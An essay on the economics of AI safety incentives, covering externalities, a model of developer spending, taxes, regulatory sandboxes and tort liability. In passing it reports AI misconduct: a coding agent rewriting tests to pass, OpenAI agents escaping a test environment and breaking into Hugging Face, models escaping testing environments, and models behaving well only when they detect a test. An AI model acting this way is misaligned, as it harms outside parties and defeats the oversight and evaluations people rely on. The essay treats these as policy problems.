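# Aligning AI developers' incentives with social welfare through regulation and subsidies for alignment research

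## Why developers spend less on safety than society would want

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Developers spend part of their money, staff time and computing power on safety. A central part of that work is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Alignment is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding good results instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and a capable model can reach a high score in ways that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program.

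Alignment research is work on methods to align AI systems and to check whether those methods worked. Much of it remains undone. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team for the problem in 2023 and wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no solution for controlling a system much smarter than people, because training methods at the time relied on people to supervise the system.

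Economists judge safety spending by its effect on social welfare, the sum of the benefits and costs to everyone it affects, including the developer, its customers, and third parties. A company usually considers only its own benefits and costs, so its best choice can differ from society's. Economists call this a market failure. Two market failures with different causes affect how much developers spend on safety.

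### Unpaid harm and free knowledge

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of disposal, but fishermen downstream lose their catch. AI systems can impose such costs too. In the summer of 2026, in an incident recounted by Xataka, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The victim was a single identifiable firm, which could at least complain or sue. A system that helped someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid could hurt millions of people, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Internalising an externality means making the decision-maker bear such a cost, so that they consider it before acting.

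The other market failure arises because published safety methods are public goods. Many developers can use a method at once, and it is hard to exclude any of them. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls the result an appropriability problem, in which the firm that develops and shares a safety technique bears the whole cost while its competitors adopt it for free. Arbel adds that a firm for which safety is a selling point has a reason to keep its discoveries secret, even where the public would gain from their release. Secrecy protects the firm's advantage but leaves other companies' systems more dangerous than they need to be.

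Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also treats safety research as a public benefit that may not bring the developer any direct financial return. It contrasts spending on this research with the much larger sums developers spend on more capable and marketable systems. Some developers have offered to provide this public benefit anyway. OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised to share the new team's results broadly and described the safety of other companies' models as an important part of its work, although OpenAI's customers would probably not pay for that.

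Either of these failures can occur without the other. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its systems caused would still have no reason to consider how much its safety methods would help its rivals. Even if governments gave every developer excellent safety methods for free, a developer that expected to avoid paying for most of the damage from a disaster would have too little reason to use them thoroughly.

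### A model of the developer's choice

A small model shows how large the gap can be and where a policy could act on it. Suppose that a developer is preparing to release a system that could cause one disaster of known size. Let *s* be its safety spending in millions of dollars, *p(s)* the chance of disaster at that level of spending, and *L* the loss that the developer itself would bear, also in millions. The developer chooses *s* to minimise

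s + L·p(s)

which is the money it spends plus the loss it should expect. Suppose also that spending reduces the risk in a regular way:

p(s) = p0·e^(−ks)

Here *p0* is the chance of disaster with no safety spending at all, and *k* measures how much each unit of spending achieves. The developer does best to go on spending until the last million dollars saves it exactly one million dollars of expected loss, which happens when k·L·p(s) = 1. Solving for *s* gives

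s = ln(k·p0·L)/k

and the risk that remains is 1/(k·L). If k·p0·L is less than 1, the cheapest course for the developer is to spend nothing.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values. With p0 = 10% and k = 0.01, each additional million dollars removes about 1% of the remaining risk, and about $69 million halves the risk. Suppose that a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $100 billion.

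| Loss that guides the choice | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Society's expected loss | Spending plus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (the developer's own) | $161 million | 2% | $2 billion | $2.16 billion |
| $100 billion (society's) | $461 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $561 million |

A developer that considers only its own potential loss of $5 billion acts reasonably by its own standards when it cuts the risk from 10% to 2% and stops, because spending another million dollars would save it only a million. That same million would save society $20 million. Society would want the developer to spend only about $300 million more, yet this would make the risk twenty times lower. The spending gap is so much smaller than the risk gap because, on this curve, the desired spending rises only with the logarithm of the loss.

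Better safety knowledge can be represented in the model as an increase in *k*. In an example with five identical developers, one could discover a method that doubles *k* to 0.02, and the other four could copy it at no cost. A perfect tax or court already makes each developer bear the full $100 billion. With the better method, each developer's spending plus expected loss falls from $561 million to $315 million, a gain of about $246 million. The five together gain about $1.2 billion, but the discoverer receives only a fifth of that. It would therefore turn down a $500 million research project to find the method, even though society would want it done.

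If a developer with only $5 billion at stake instead gets the better method for free, its remaining risk falls from 2% to 1%. It also cuts its safety spending from $161 million to $115 million, because it can now buy more protection with less money. With that method, the right level of risk for society would be 0.05%, so the developer's risk is still twenty times too high. Making developers pay for harm and funding research cannot substitute for each other, which is the case for using more than one instrument.

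Of the main policy instruments, liability and taxes raise *L*, tax credits lower the price a developer pays for each unit of *s*, and research grants raise *k*. Safety rules require a minimum level of precaution, whatever the developer would have chosen.

The model leaves out competition between developers, although a developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not. It assumes that everyone agrees about the risk, but a developer may be more optimistic than the public or the regulator. It also assumes that the developer will release the system, so it cannot show when society would prefer that the developer not release it. It counts only the money spent on safety, but developers also give up performance and time to make a system safer, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. The biggest simplification is probably *k*, because the formula assumes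 that more spending reliably makes the system safer.

### The rewards that already exist

Even without regulation, a developer has some reason to spend on safety. With the numbers above, it begins to spend as soon as it has more than $1 billion to lose, and a large developer can lose that much in cancelled contracts and lawsuits. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. According to Xataka, the company stopped one kind of training of its Astra model for two weeks and introduced a monitoring system, in which detectors that need little computing power scan a model's activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI agents for review. The monitoring, which no law required, can add about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work already needs.

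A market for safety can exist even where an industry has written it off. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, and that the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other manufacturers use the design, and it went on to become one of the best-known car brands in the world. The example applies only partly to AI. A seat belt protects the buyer and his passengers, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who did not buy it. Buyers can also see a seat belt more easily than they can judge whether an AI system is safe.

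*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models these market rewards mathematically. In the supply chain it studies, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but occasionally it makes a harmful mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or exposes it to penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for additional safety training to make mistakes rarer. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

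The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds whatever safety training it wants, and competes for customers. In the basic version, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it invests only because a safer model commands a higher fee.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and a firm with lower costs takes business from its competitors. The firm counts that business as a gain, although for the industry it is partly a transfer. Firms can even invest more than is best for "market welfare", which adds consumers' benefit from the goods they buy to industry profits, but only if many firms sell similar products. When similarity is 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, the formula puts the threshold at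 eight firms. However, competition also reduces profits, and with them the return on any investment, so stronger competition can reduce total safety investment.

The provider, which corresponds to the developer in the model above, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits all the firms, but it recovers only the share of that benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it considers only half of the gain when deciding how much to invest. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but because they negotiate separately, none of them has a reason to offer the money. This is the same positive externality as before, except that the benefit goes to the provider's customers instead of its rivals.

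Tsoy then compares the instruments:

- Audits that impose a minimum level of safety never reduce total investment in this model. A moderate minimum for the provider raises both industry profit and market welfare as long as the firms are still investing too and are investing at least as much as would be optimal. An excessive one can drive the provider out of the market, and an excessive minimum for the firms can lead them to give up the model.
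- Higher fines for accidents increase investment and cost the government nothing, but they lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI.
- Subsidies increase both investment and profits, at public expense, and their effect depends on who receives them. While the firms are doing safety work of their own, a subsidy to them raises the total. A subsidy to the provider at that point mostly changes who does the work, because the firms cut back as the provider does more.

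In an extension of the model, shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover it. Additional liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the added cost shrinks the whole business and investment may fall.

These results are theoretical, use no data on real companies, and assume that every regulation is perfectly enforced. What counts as "too much safety" also depends on how welfare is measured. The main analysis uses market welfare, which leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and when Tsoy adds that harm, the best level of investment can rise or fall. The most important limitation is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller, frequent errors that decline predictably with more training data. The firm that deploys the model suffers much of the damage from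 those errors, so its own loss is fairly close to society's. The finding that competition increases safety investment depends on that closeness, so it cannot be applied to a disaster in which the developer bears a twentieth of the damage. The finding about the provider is harder to dismiss because it depends on benefits that spill over to other firms, whatever the size of the accident.

### The superalignment pledge

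A developer could in principle decide to spend more than its own interest requires. The best-documented attempt is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the alignment of systems much smarter than humans within four years. In the announcement, which Leike and Sutskever wrote, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", compute being the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

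Less than a year later, both men had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team's allocation never came close to 20%, citing six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, reported that the team received around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

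The evidence has weaknesses. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The pledge was also vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, even the New Yorker's figure would have been compatible with the promise if the team had lasted until its fourth year. OpenAI had also said it expected other teams to contribute.

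Factors besides commercial pressure also played a role. Most of Kahn's sources said that access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had then lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones.

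Even so, the episode is what one would expect from the model above. The pledge called for a higher *s* but changed nothing else. Falling short of it did not increase the loss that OpenAI would bear in a disaster, and the price of safety work stayed the same. Every quarter the team's request competed with products that would bring in revenue, and no outsider could check the result or enforce the promise.

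A more recent pledge has also fallen short, though by less. In September 2026 Altman promised to match a commitment by Anthropic, a rival developer, to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that no one had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged the access narrower than Altman had promised.

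Developers do sometimes go beyond statements and slow their own work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training of new advanced models by six weeks, which the company described as unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said in *People must remain in control of the future* that this had "a real competitive cost". It added that it had made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and it asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind.

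## Taxes on expected and actual harm

A tax, like the shared standards that OpenAI asked for, would apply to every developer in a country. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could use taxes to correct markets whose prices leave out harm to other people. A Pigouvian tax equals that harm.

The standard example is a smoky factory. Suppose the smoke from each tonne of steel costs the neighbours $4, and the government charges the factory $4 for it. The factory can fit a filter if that costs less than $4 a tonne, stop making steel that earns it less than $4 a tonne, or pay the tax. The government has to know the harm, but it can leave the factory to work out the cheapest response. The tax should fall on the smoke rather than the steel, because a tax on steel might lead the factory to make less of it but would give it no reason to buy a filter.

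A government can collect such a tax after the harm, based on what happened (ex post), or before the harm, based on what it expects (ex ante). The choice hardly matters for smoke, because the damage is steady and both the government and the polluter can measure it. It matters more for AI, because a system may do no damage for years and then a great deal, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

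In the model of the developer's choice, a perfect tax on actual harm raises *L* to society's $100 billion, but the developer multiplies that loss by its own estimate of the risk. If it believes the starting risk is 1% when the true figure is 10%, it will spend $230 million instead of $461 million, which leaves the true risk ten times too high. If it believes the starting risk is 0.1%, it will spend nothing despite the tax.

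### A developer more optimistic than society

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) builds an economic model around this disagreement, with one developer, *N* identical households and two periods, which represent the short run and the long run. The developer has already designed an AI product and sells licences to use it. Users will pay less for a licence the more harm they expect the product to do to them. The price does not reflect harm to everyone else, such as fraud or distorted elections, and this harm grows with the number of users.

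In the first period the developer can sell to everybody or release the product to a limited group to learn how harmful it is. The paper calls this beta testing, and uses the term to cover red-teaming as well, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. If *m* people take part, the chance that the test produces information is

(m/M)^α

where *M* is the number of participants that guarantees an answer and *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how useful small tests are. The closer *α* is to zero, the more a small test can reveal. In the second period the developer either sells to everybody or withdraws the product.

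Let *v* be the product's value to a user, after subtracting the harm that users expect to suffer themselves. The developer is a monopolist and can charge all of it. Let *h* be the harm that each additional user does to each member of the public. The developer suffers this harm too, but only as one person among many. Without regulation, it therefore releases the product in the second period if

v ≥ hD

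where *hD* is its own estimate of *h*. Society wants a release only if

v ≥ (N + 1)·hS

where *hS* is society's estimate and *N* + 1 counts all the households and the developer. The developer ignores almost everyone's share of the harm, and it also underestimates each share. A tax can make it count the other shares, but changing its estimate is harder. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the two sides start with different beliefs and that neither persuades the other, although both learn from a test.

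The developer also wants to test on too many people. A test in this model exposes real people to the product, so a larger one yields more information but does more harm. The best size, up to a maximum of *M*, is

m = M·(α·Λ·N/M)^(1/(1−α))

where *Λ* is the gain per user that the tester expects from learning the answer, divided by the immediate loss on each test user and weighted for the importance of the two periods. An optimistic developer has a higher *Λ* than society, because it expects good news and ignores most of the harm.

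### Where each tax goes wrong

As an illustration, suppose a product is worth $10 to each user and does either $2 or $22 of harm to other people per user. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $12 of harm. The developer thinks the lower figure is 90% likely, so it expects $4. Because the harm is spread across many households, the developer's own share is too small to matter.

Society expects to lose $2 per user from an immediate release, so it would rather not have one. Under a tax on actual harm, the developer expects to pay $4 per user and keep $6, so it releases the product to everybody without a test. If society's odds are right, there is a 50% chance that the developer will owe $22 per user, but only after the harm has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the same tax would work perfectly if the developer shared society's beliefs.

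Even that result fails under limited liability, which protects a company's owners from having to pay more than the company has. The paper models this by capping the tax in each period at that period's revenue, here $10 per user. A developer that fully shares society's view then expects to pay either $2 or $10, an average of $6, so it releases the product for an expected profit of $4. The same limit applies when courts order a company to pay damages.

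A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the $12 of expected harm per user. The developer would then lose $2 on each $10 sale, whatever it believed about the risk.

| Tax | Developer's view of the risk | Tax it expects per user | Profit it expects per user | Immediate full release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On actual harm | Same as society's | $12 | −$2 | No |
| On actual harm | Optimistic | $4 | $6 | Yes |
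| On actual harm, up to revenue | Same as society's | $6 | $4 | Yes |
| On actual harm, up to revenue | Optimistic | $2.80 | $7.20 | Yes |
| On expected harm, in advance | Either | $12 | −$2 | No |

Under the tax on expected harm, the developer has an incentive to run too large a test. Society and the developer now both lose $2 on each test user. If the test shows that the harm is only $2, a full release will gain $8 per user. Society gives this a 50% chance, so it values the information at $4 per future user. The developer gives it a 90% chance and values the information at $7.20, or 1.8 times as much. The developer's preferred test is therefore at least 1.8 times as large as society's, unless it reaches the maximum size first. Limited liability makes this worse because the tax can then take only the $10 of revenue. An extra test user therefore costs the developer almost nothing, while society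 still expects to lose $2.

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that corrects for the developer's optimism, but the tax depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. Optimists would pay a higher tax, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist if asked.

The correction matters much less for the final release than for the test. At release it covers only the developer's own share of the harm, one part in *N* + 1, but before the test it must also cover the profit the developer hopes to make from all its later users. A regulator can therefore use a tax on expected harm to get the release decision almost exactly right without knowing what the developer thinks, so the paper's argument against such a tax mainly concerns the size of the test.

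### Permission instead of a price

The paper's alternative is a two-stage rule. The regulator approves a full release at once if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it allows a test limited to the number of people that society would choose. After the test, it either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the example, it would permit the release if the harm turned out to be $2 and forbid it at $22.

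To set the limit on test size, the regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the one that is best for society, so each runs the largest test allowed. Limited liability does not matter, because the rule does not depend on collecting money. Within the model, the limit gives the best possible outcome.

The paper's claim that taxes cannot match this result applies to linear taxes, which charge the same amount for every licence. An appendix describes a tax that is zero if the developer sells exactly the right number of licences and at least its entire revenue otherwise. This tax works as well as the rule, but it is effectively a licence with a tax as the penalty.

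Regulators already use similar arrangements in other fields. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, where firms could try new financial products on a limited group of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have followed. Pilot programmes for self-driving cars confine them to certain areas and conditions. For AI, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Her proposal was still a framework in late November and had not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Testing in isolation would avoid the public exposure that tests involve in the model.

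How well the two-stage rule would work for advanced AI depends partly on whether a withdrawal ends the harm. That is plausible for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the files. A withdrawal also would not stop an epidemic that someone had started with a model's help.

The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a small test does little damage. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from testing environments and caused trouble for third parties. The damage from an escape depends on what the system can do and where it gets in, so limiting the number of test users gives little protection.

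The test must also be informative. A test with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that affects one user in a million. Adding more users would not help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

"Optimal" in the paper means optimal according to society's beliefs. If the developer in the example is right and the expected harm is $4, the rule holds back a product that would have brought a net gain of $6 per user. A regulator that is too optimistic will approve products it should have tested. Guerreiro and colleagues call it natural to assume that developers are the optimists, yet the disagreement they cite is partly among leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that dominant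 firms may influence a regulator to serve their own interests.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles made a weaker claim in an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised September 2024). In that version, the developer first decides how far to go beyond existing technology, and uncertainty about harm grows with that distance. Testing and approval do not guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator sees anything. The 2025 version reaches the social optimum partly because it leaves out this decision. This omission is serious for frontier AI, because how powerful a model the developer trains may matter more than how it releases the model.

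### Prices against quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared taxes with limits when the regulator does not know a firm's costs. A regulator that sets a price, such as a tax, may misjudge how much the firm will do in response, while one that sets a quantity may misjudge how expensive that quantity will be. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his result, quantities are better when the marginal cost curve is flatter than the marginal benefit curve, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity.

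For the single disaster in the earlier model, Weitzman's reasoning would favour a tax. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, removing a percentage point of risk always saves society an expected $1 billion, but each point costs more to remove than the last. Going from 10% to 9% costs about $11 million, while going from 2% to 1% costs about $69 million. A tax that made the developer bear the full $100 billion would lead it to the right level of risk even if only the developer knew *k*, the effectiveness of its safety spending.

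Guerreiro and colleagues argue for limits for a different reason. In Weitzman's model, the firm knows something useful that the regulator does not, and a tax lets it act on that knowledge. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the optimistic developer also acts on its private beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong from society's point of view. How much a government should rely on taxes therefore depends partly on whether it thinks developers know more about the danger than it does or are deceiving themselves.

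A government can also cap the total amount of an activity and let companies trade shares of it, as many do with carbon emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system to reduce the computation that AI uses, which is meant to lower emissions and help academics and small companies compete. A safety version would have to cap risk instead of computation, because two systems that need the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

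Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. Taking the money in advance would avoid the problem of limited liability, up to the size of the deposit. It would do less to counter developers' optimism about safety, because a developer that expected no problems would expect its money back.

### Choosing what to tax

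Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare possible bases for an AI tax, meaning what the tax is charged on. They conclude that the closer a base is to the harmful activity, the stronger the case for using the tax to change behaviour. A base closer to profits or revenue suits a tax meant to redistribute gains or pay for oversight.

In the model of the developer's choice, a tax that stays the same however much the developer spends on safety does not change the best *s*. It may make the product unprofitable and so prevent its release, but it will not make a released product safer. A tax can do that only if its base makes the tax fall when the risk falls.

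**Compute.** Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a tax on it could slow the development of larger systems. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on buying data-centre time would cover both training and use of models, but that large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Taxing all compute use, including a company's own, would prevent this. Alignment research also needs compute, so a tax without an exemption would make that research more expensive. OpenAI's superalignment team struggled to get enough compute even without such a tax.

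A tax on data-centre electricity is easier to collect because utilities already meter it, but the appropriate rate reflects the harm from emissions rather than from AI outputs. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to curb emissions. At their upper estimate of 0.34 watt-hours per query, this would add less than two thousandths of a cent to each query, whether the answer was harmless or dangerous.

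Language models read and write text in units called tokens, and developers commonly charge business customers by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on that bill. At a 10% rate, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of use. The company that provides the computing power would check the developer's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies by language, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different model families. They propose the tax to protect public budgets and living standards if AI replaces workers, not to remedy misalignment.

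In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put token taxes in a wider theory of how governments could raise money as AI replaces human labour. They treat a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, which discourages investment, and a tax on tokens as a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the token tax while people remain the main consumers, but only for final use by consumers, because taxing the tools a business uses in production would distort how it produces. They say they do not analyse taxes meant to internalise social harms or existential risks. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the paper.

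The business exemption can make sense in a tax meant to raise revenue, but not in one meant to improve safety, because a dangerous system is no safer when its user is a company. This kind of token tax would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not serving a consumer. A token tax also does not cover training, and a developer pays the same on a million tokens from a carefully tested model as on a million from one developed recklessly.

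**Revenue and profits.** Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may suit the risks of very large models, because it falls on the companies that gain most from building them. Such a tax needs no technical definition of AI, but they note that it does not distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones or price any particular harm.

**Measured risk.** Taxing measured risk would work best in the model. A regulator that could measure the risk could multiply it by the $95 billion of damage that the developer would not otherwise bear, and charge the result before release. The developer would then have the right incentive to reduce risk, since cutting it from 2% to 0.1% would lower the tax from $1.9 billion to $95 million. Faivre and Cen discuss a cruder version that taxes developers less if their systems score well on safety benchmarks. They warn that companies could learn to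 pass the benchmarks while changing little about the underlying risk. Of the AI harms they survey, they consider catastrophic risk especially hard to price because its probability and size are speculative.

### Raising money without changing behaviour

A tax that does not change *L* can still improve safety if the government spends the revenue on alignment research, which could raise *k* for every developer. Faivre and Cen make a similar case for using AI taxes to fund oversight, and cite the fees that tobacco companies pay to help finance their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Even a very low tax on a large industry could multiply that budget. The law would have to reserve the money for this purpose, or it could go to unrelated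 spending.

A tax meant to change behaviour has to be as high as the harm, and it raises less money the better it works. A low-rate tax on something companies will keep doing is a more dependable source of revenue. Such a tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

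No government appears to have adopted a tax on the expected or actual harm from misaligned AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the American options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, along with general tax reforms, but has no category for the risk that a system poses. The proposals in Congress described in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) range from token taxes to a tax on the energy that data centres use, and are meant to spread the wealth from AI. A bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would spend token tax revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to take a 50% share in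 leading AI companies. This would give the public half of the gains but would not make an unsafe release more expensive than a safe one.

Taxes on the industry's physical inputs have advanced further. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Outside the United States, many governments collect ordinary consumption taxes on digital services. But American states have more often used tax policy to attract data centres. TechRadar reports that Ohio's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment cost $1.6 billion in 2026, when the state had expected it to cost $136 million. The $1.6 billion is about 160 times the most that Congress provided for the federal centre. Ohio's governor has since paused new applications for the exemption.

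## Liability and insurance for harm to outsiders

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even a stranger with whom they had no contract. If the claim succeeds, the court awards damages, a sum meant to return the victim to their position before the injury. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent accidents, so liability works much like a tax on actual harm. Unlike with a tax, the victim has to bring the case and receives the money, and the court needs legal grounds to order payment.

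### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

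In the model of the developer's choice, Hand's test leads to the level of care that society wants. A developer that stops at $161 million is negligent, because it has left out a precaution that costs $1 million and saves society $20 million. It is no longer negligent once it has spent $461 million, so if it could pay any judgment, it would spend that much to avoid the threat of enormous damages. A 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster remains, and the victims bear almost all of that risk, because nobody owes them anything if it happens.

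Strict liability makes the defendant pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The court must still find that the defendant caused the harm, but it does not have to judge the defendant's conduct. The developer again spends $461 million but also bears the remaining risk, valued at $100 million.

Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why it matters who bears that remainder. Suppose a system would earn $500 million before safety costs, and its total value to society, before counting harm, is the same. Under negligence, the developer spends $461 million on safety, releases the system and keeps $39 million. The release also causes $100 million of expected harm, so society loses $61 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count that harm, so it would not release the system. Strict liability therefore affects how much risky activity companies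 undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

Strict liability can also prevent releases that would benefit society. If customers would gain a further $200 million that the developer could not capture in its prices, the release would be good for society, but strict liability would still prevent it. This is the main economic objection to applying strict liability to a technology with wide benefits.

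The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is a poor fit for frontier AI. Courts usually ask whether the defendant failed to take a specific precaution, and seldom whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. A developer could take every precaution known to the industry and still release a misaligned system, because no known precaution reliably prevents misalignment. Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that in American law includes blasting with explosives. Strict liability applies to such activities because they remain very dangerous even when carried out with care.

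### What the law offered Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these rules because the victim was an outsider to OpenAI's work and the damage was small enough for a court to handle. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's production infrastructure, part of a four-and-a-half-day campaign by OpenAI's agents. The agents had objectives, tools and permission to take many steps without a person directing each one. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they had broken out of a testing environment.

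OpenAI acknowledged that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the breach and blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to statements quoted in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Hugging Face had to find the intruders and repair its systems at its own expense, unless OpenAI agreed to pay or a court ordered it to.

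Existing American law gave Hugging Face several possible claims, each with a weakness. To show negligence, the company would have to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged.

Reasonable care has since become somewhat easier to define. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices include giving agents as little access as possible, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls. The list creates no liability and appeared three months after the breach, but a court in a later case could use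 it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows prosecutions and also lets some victims sue. It was written for people who break into computers on purpose. If nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, a court would have to decide whose intention counts. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential order that told prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted computer crime, including the use of agents to access data illegally for unlawful purposes. The order does not settle how the law treats an agent that breaks in to finish a legitimate task.

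Product liability, which is often strict, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have typically classed software as a service, which puts it outside these rules. Makers of self-driving technology also avoided liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury for the first time held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Even if courts begin to treat AI systems as products, they might not extend the rules to a research model that OpenAI never sold.

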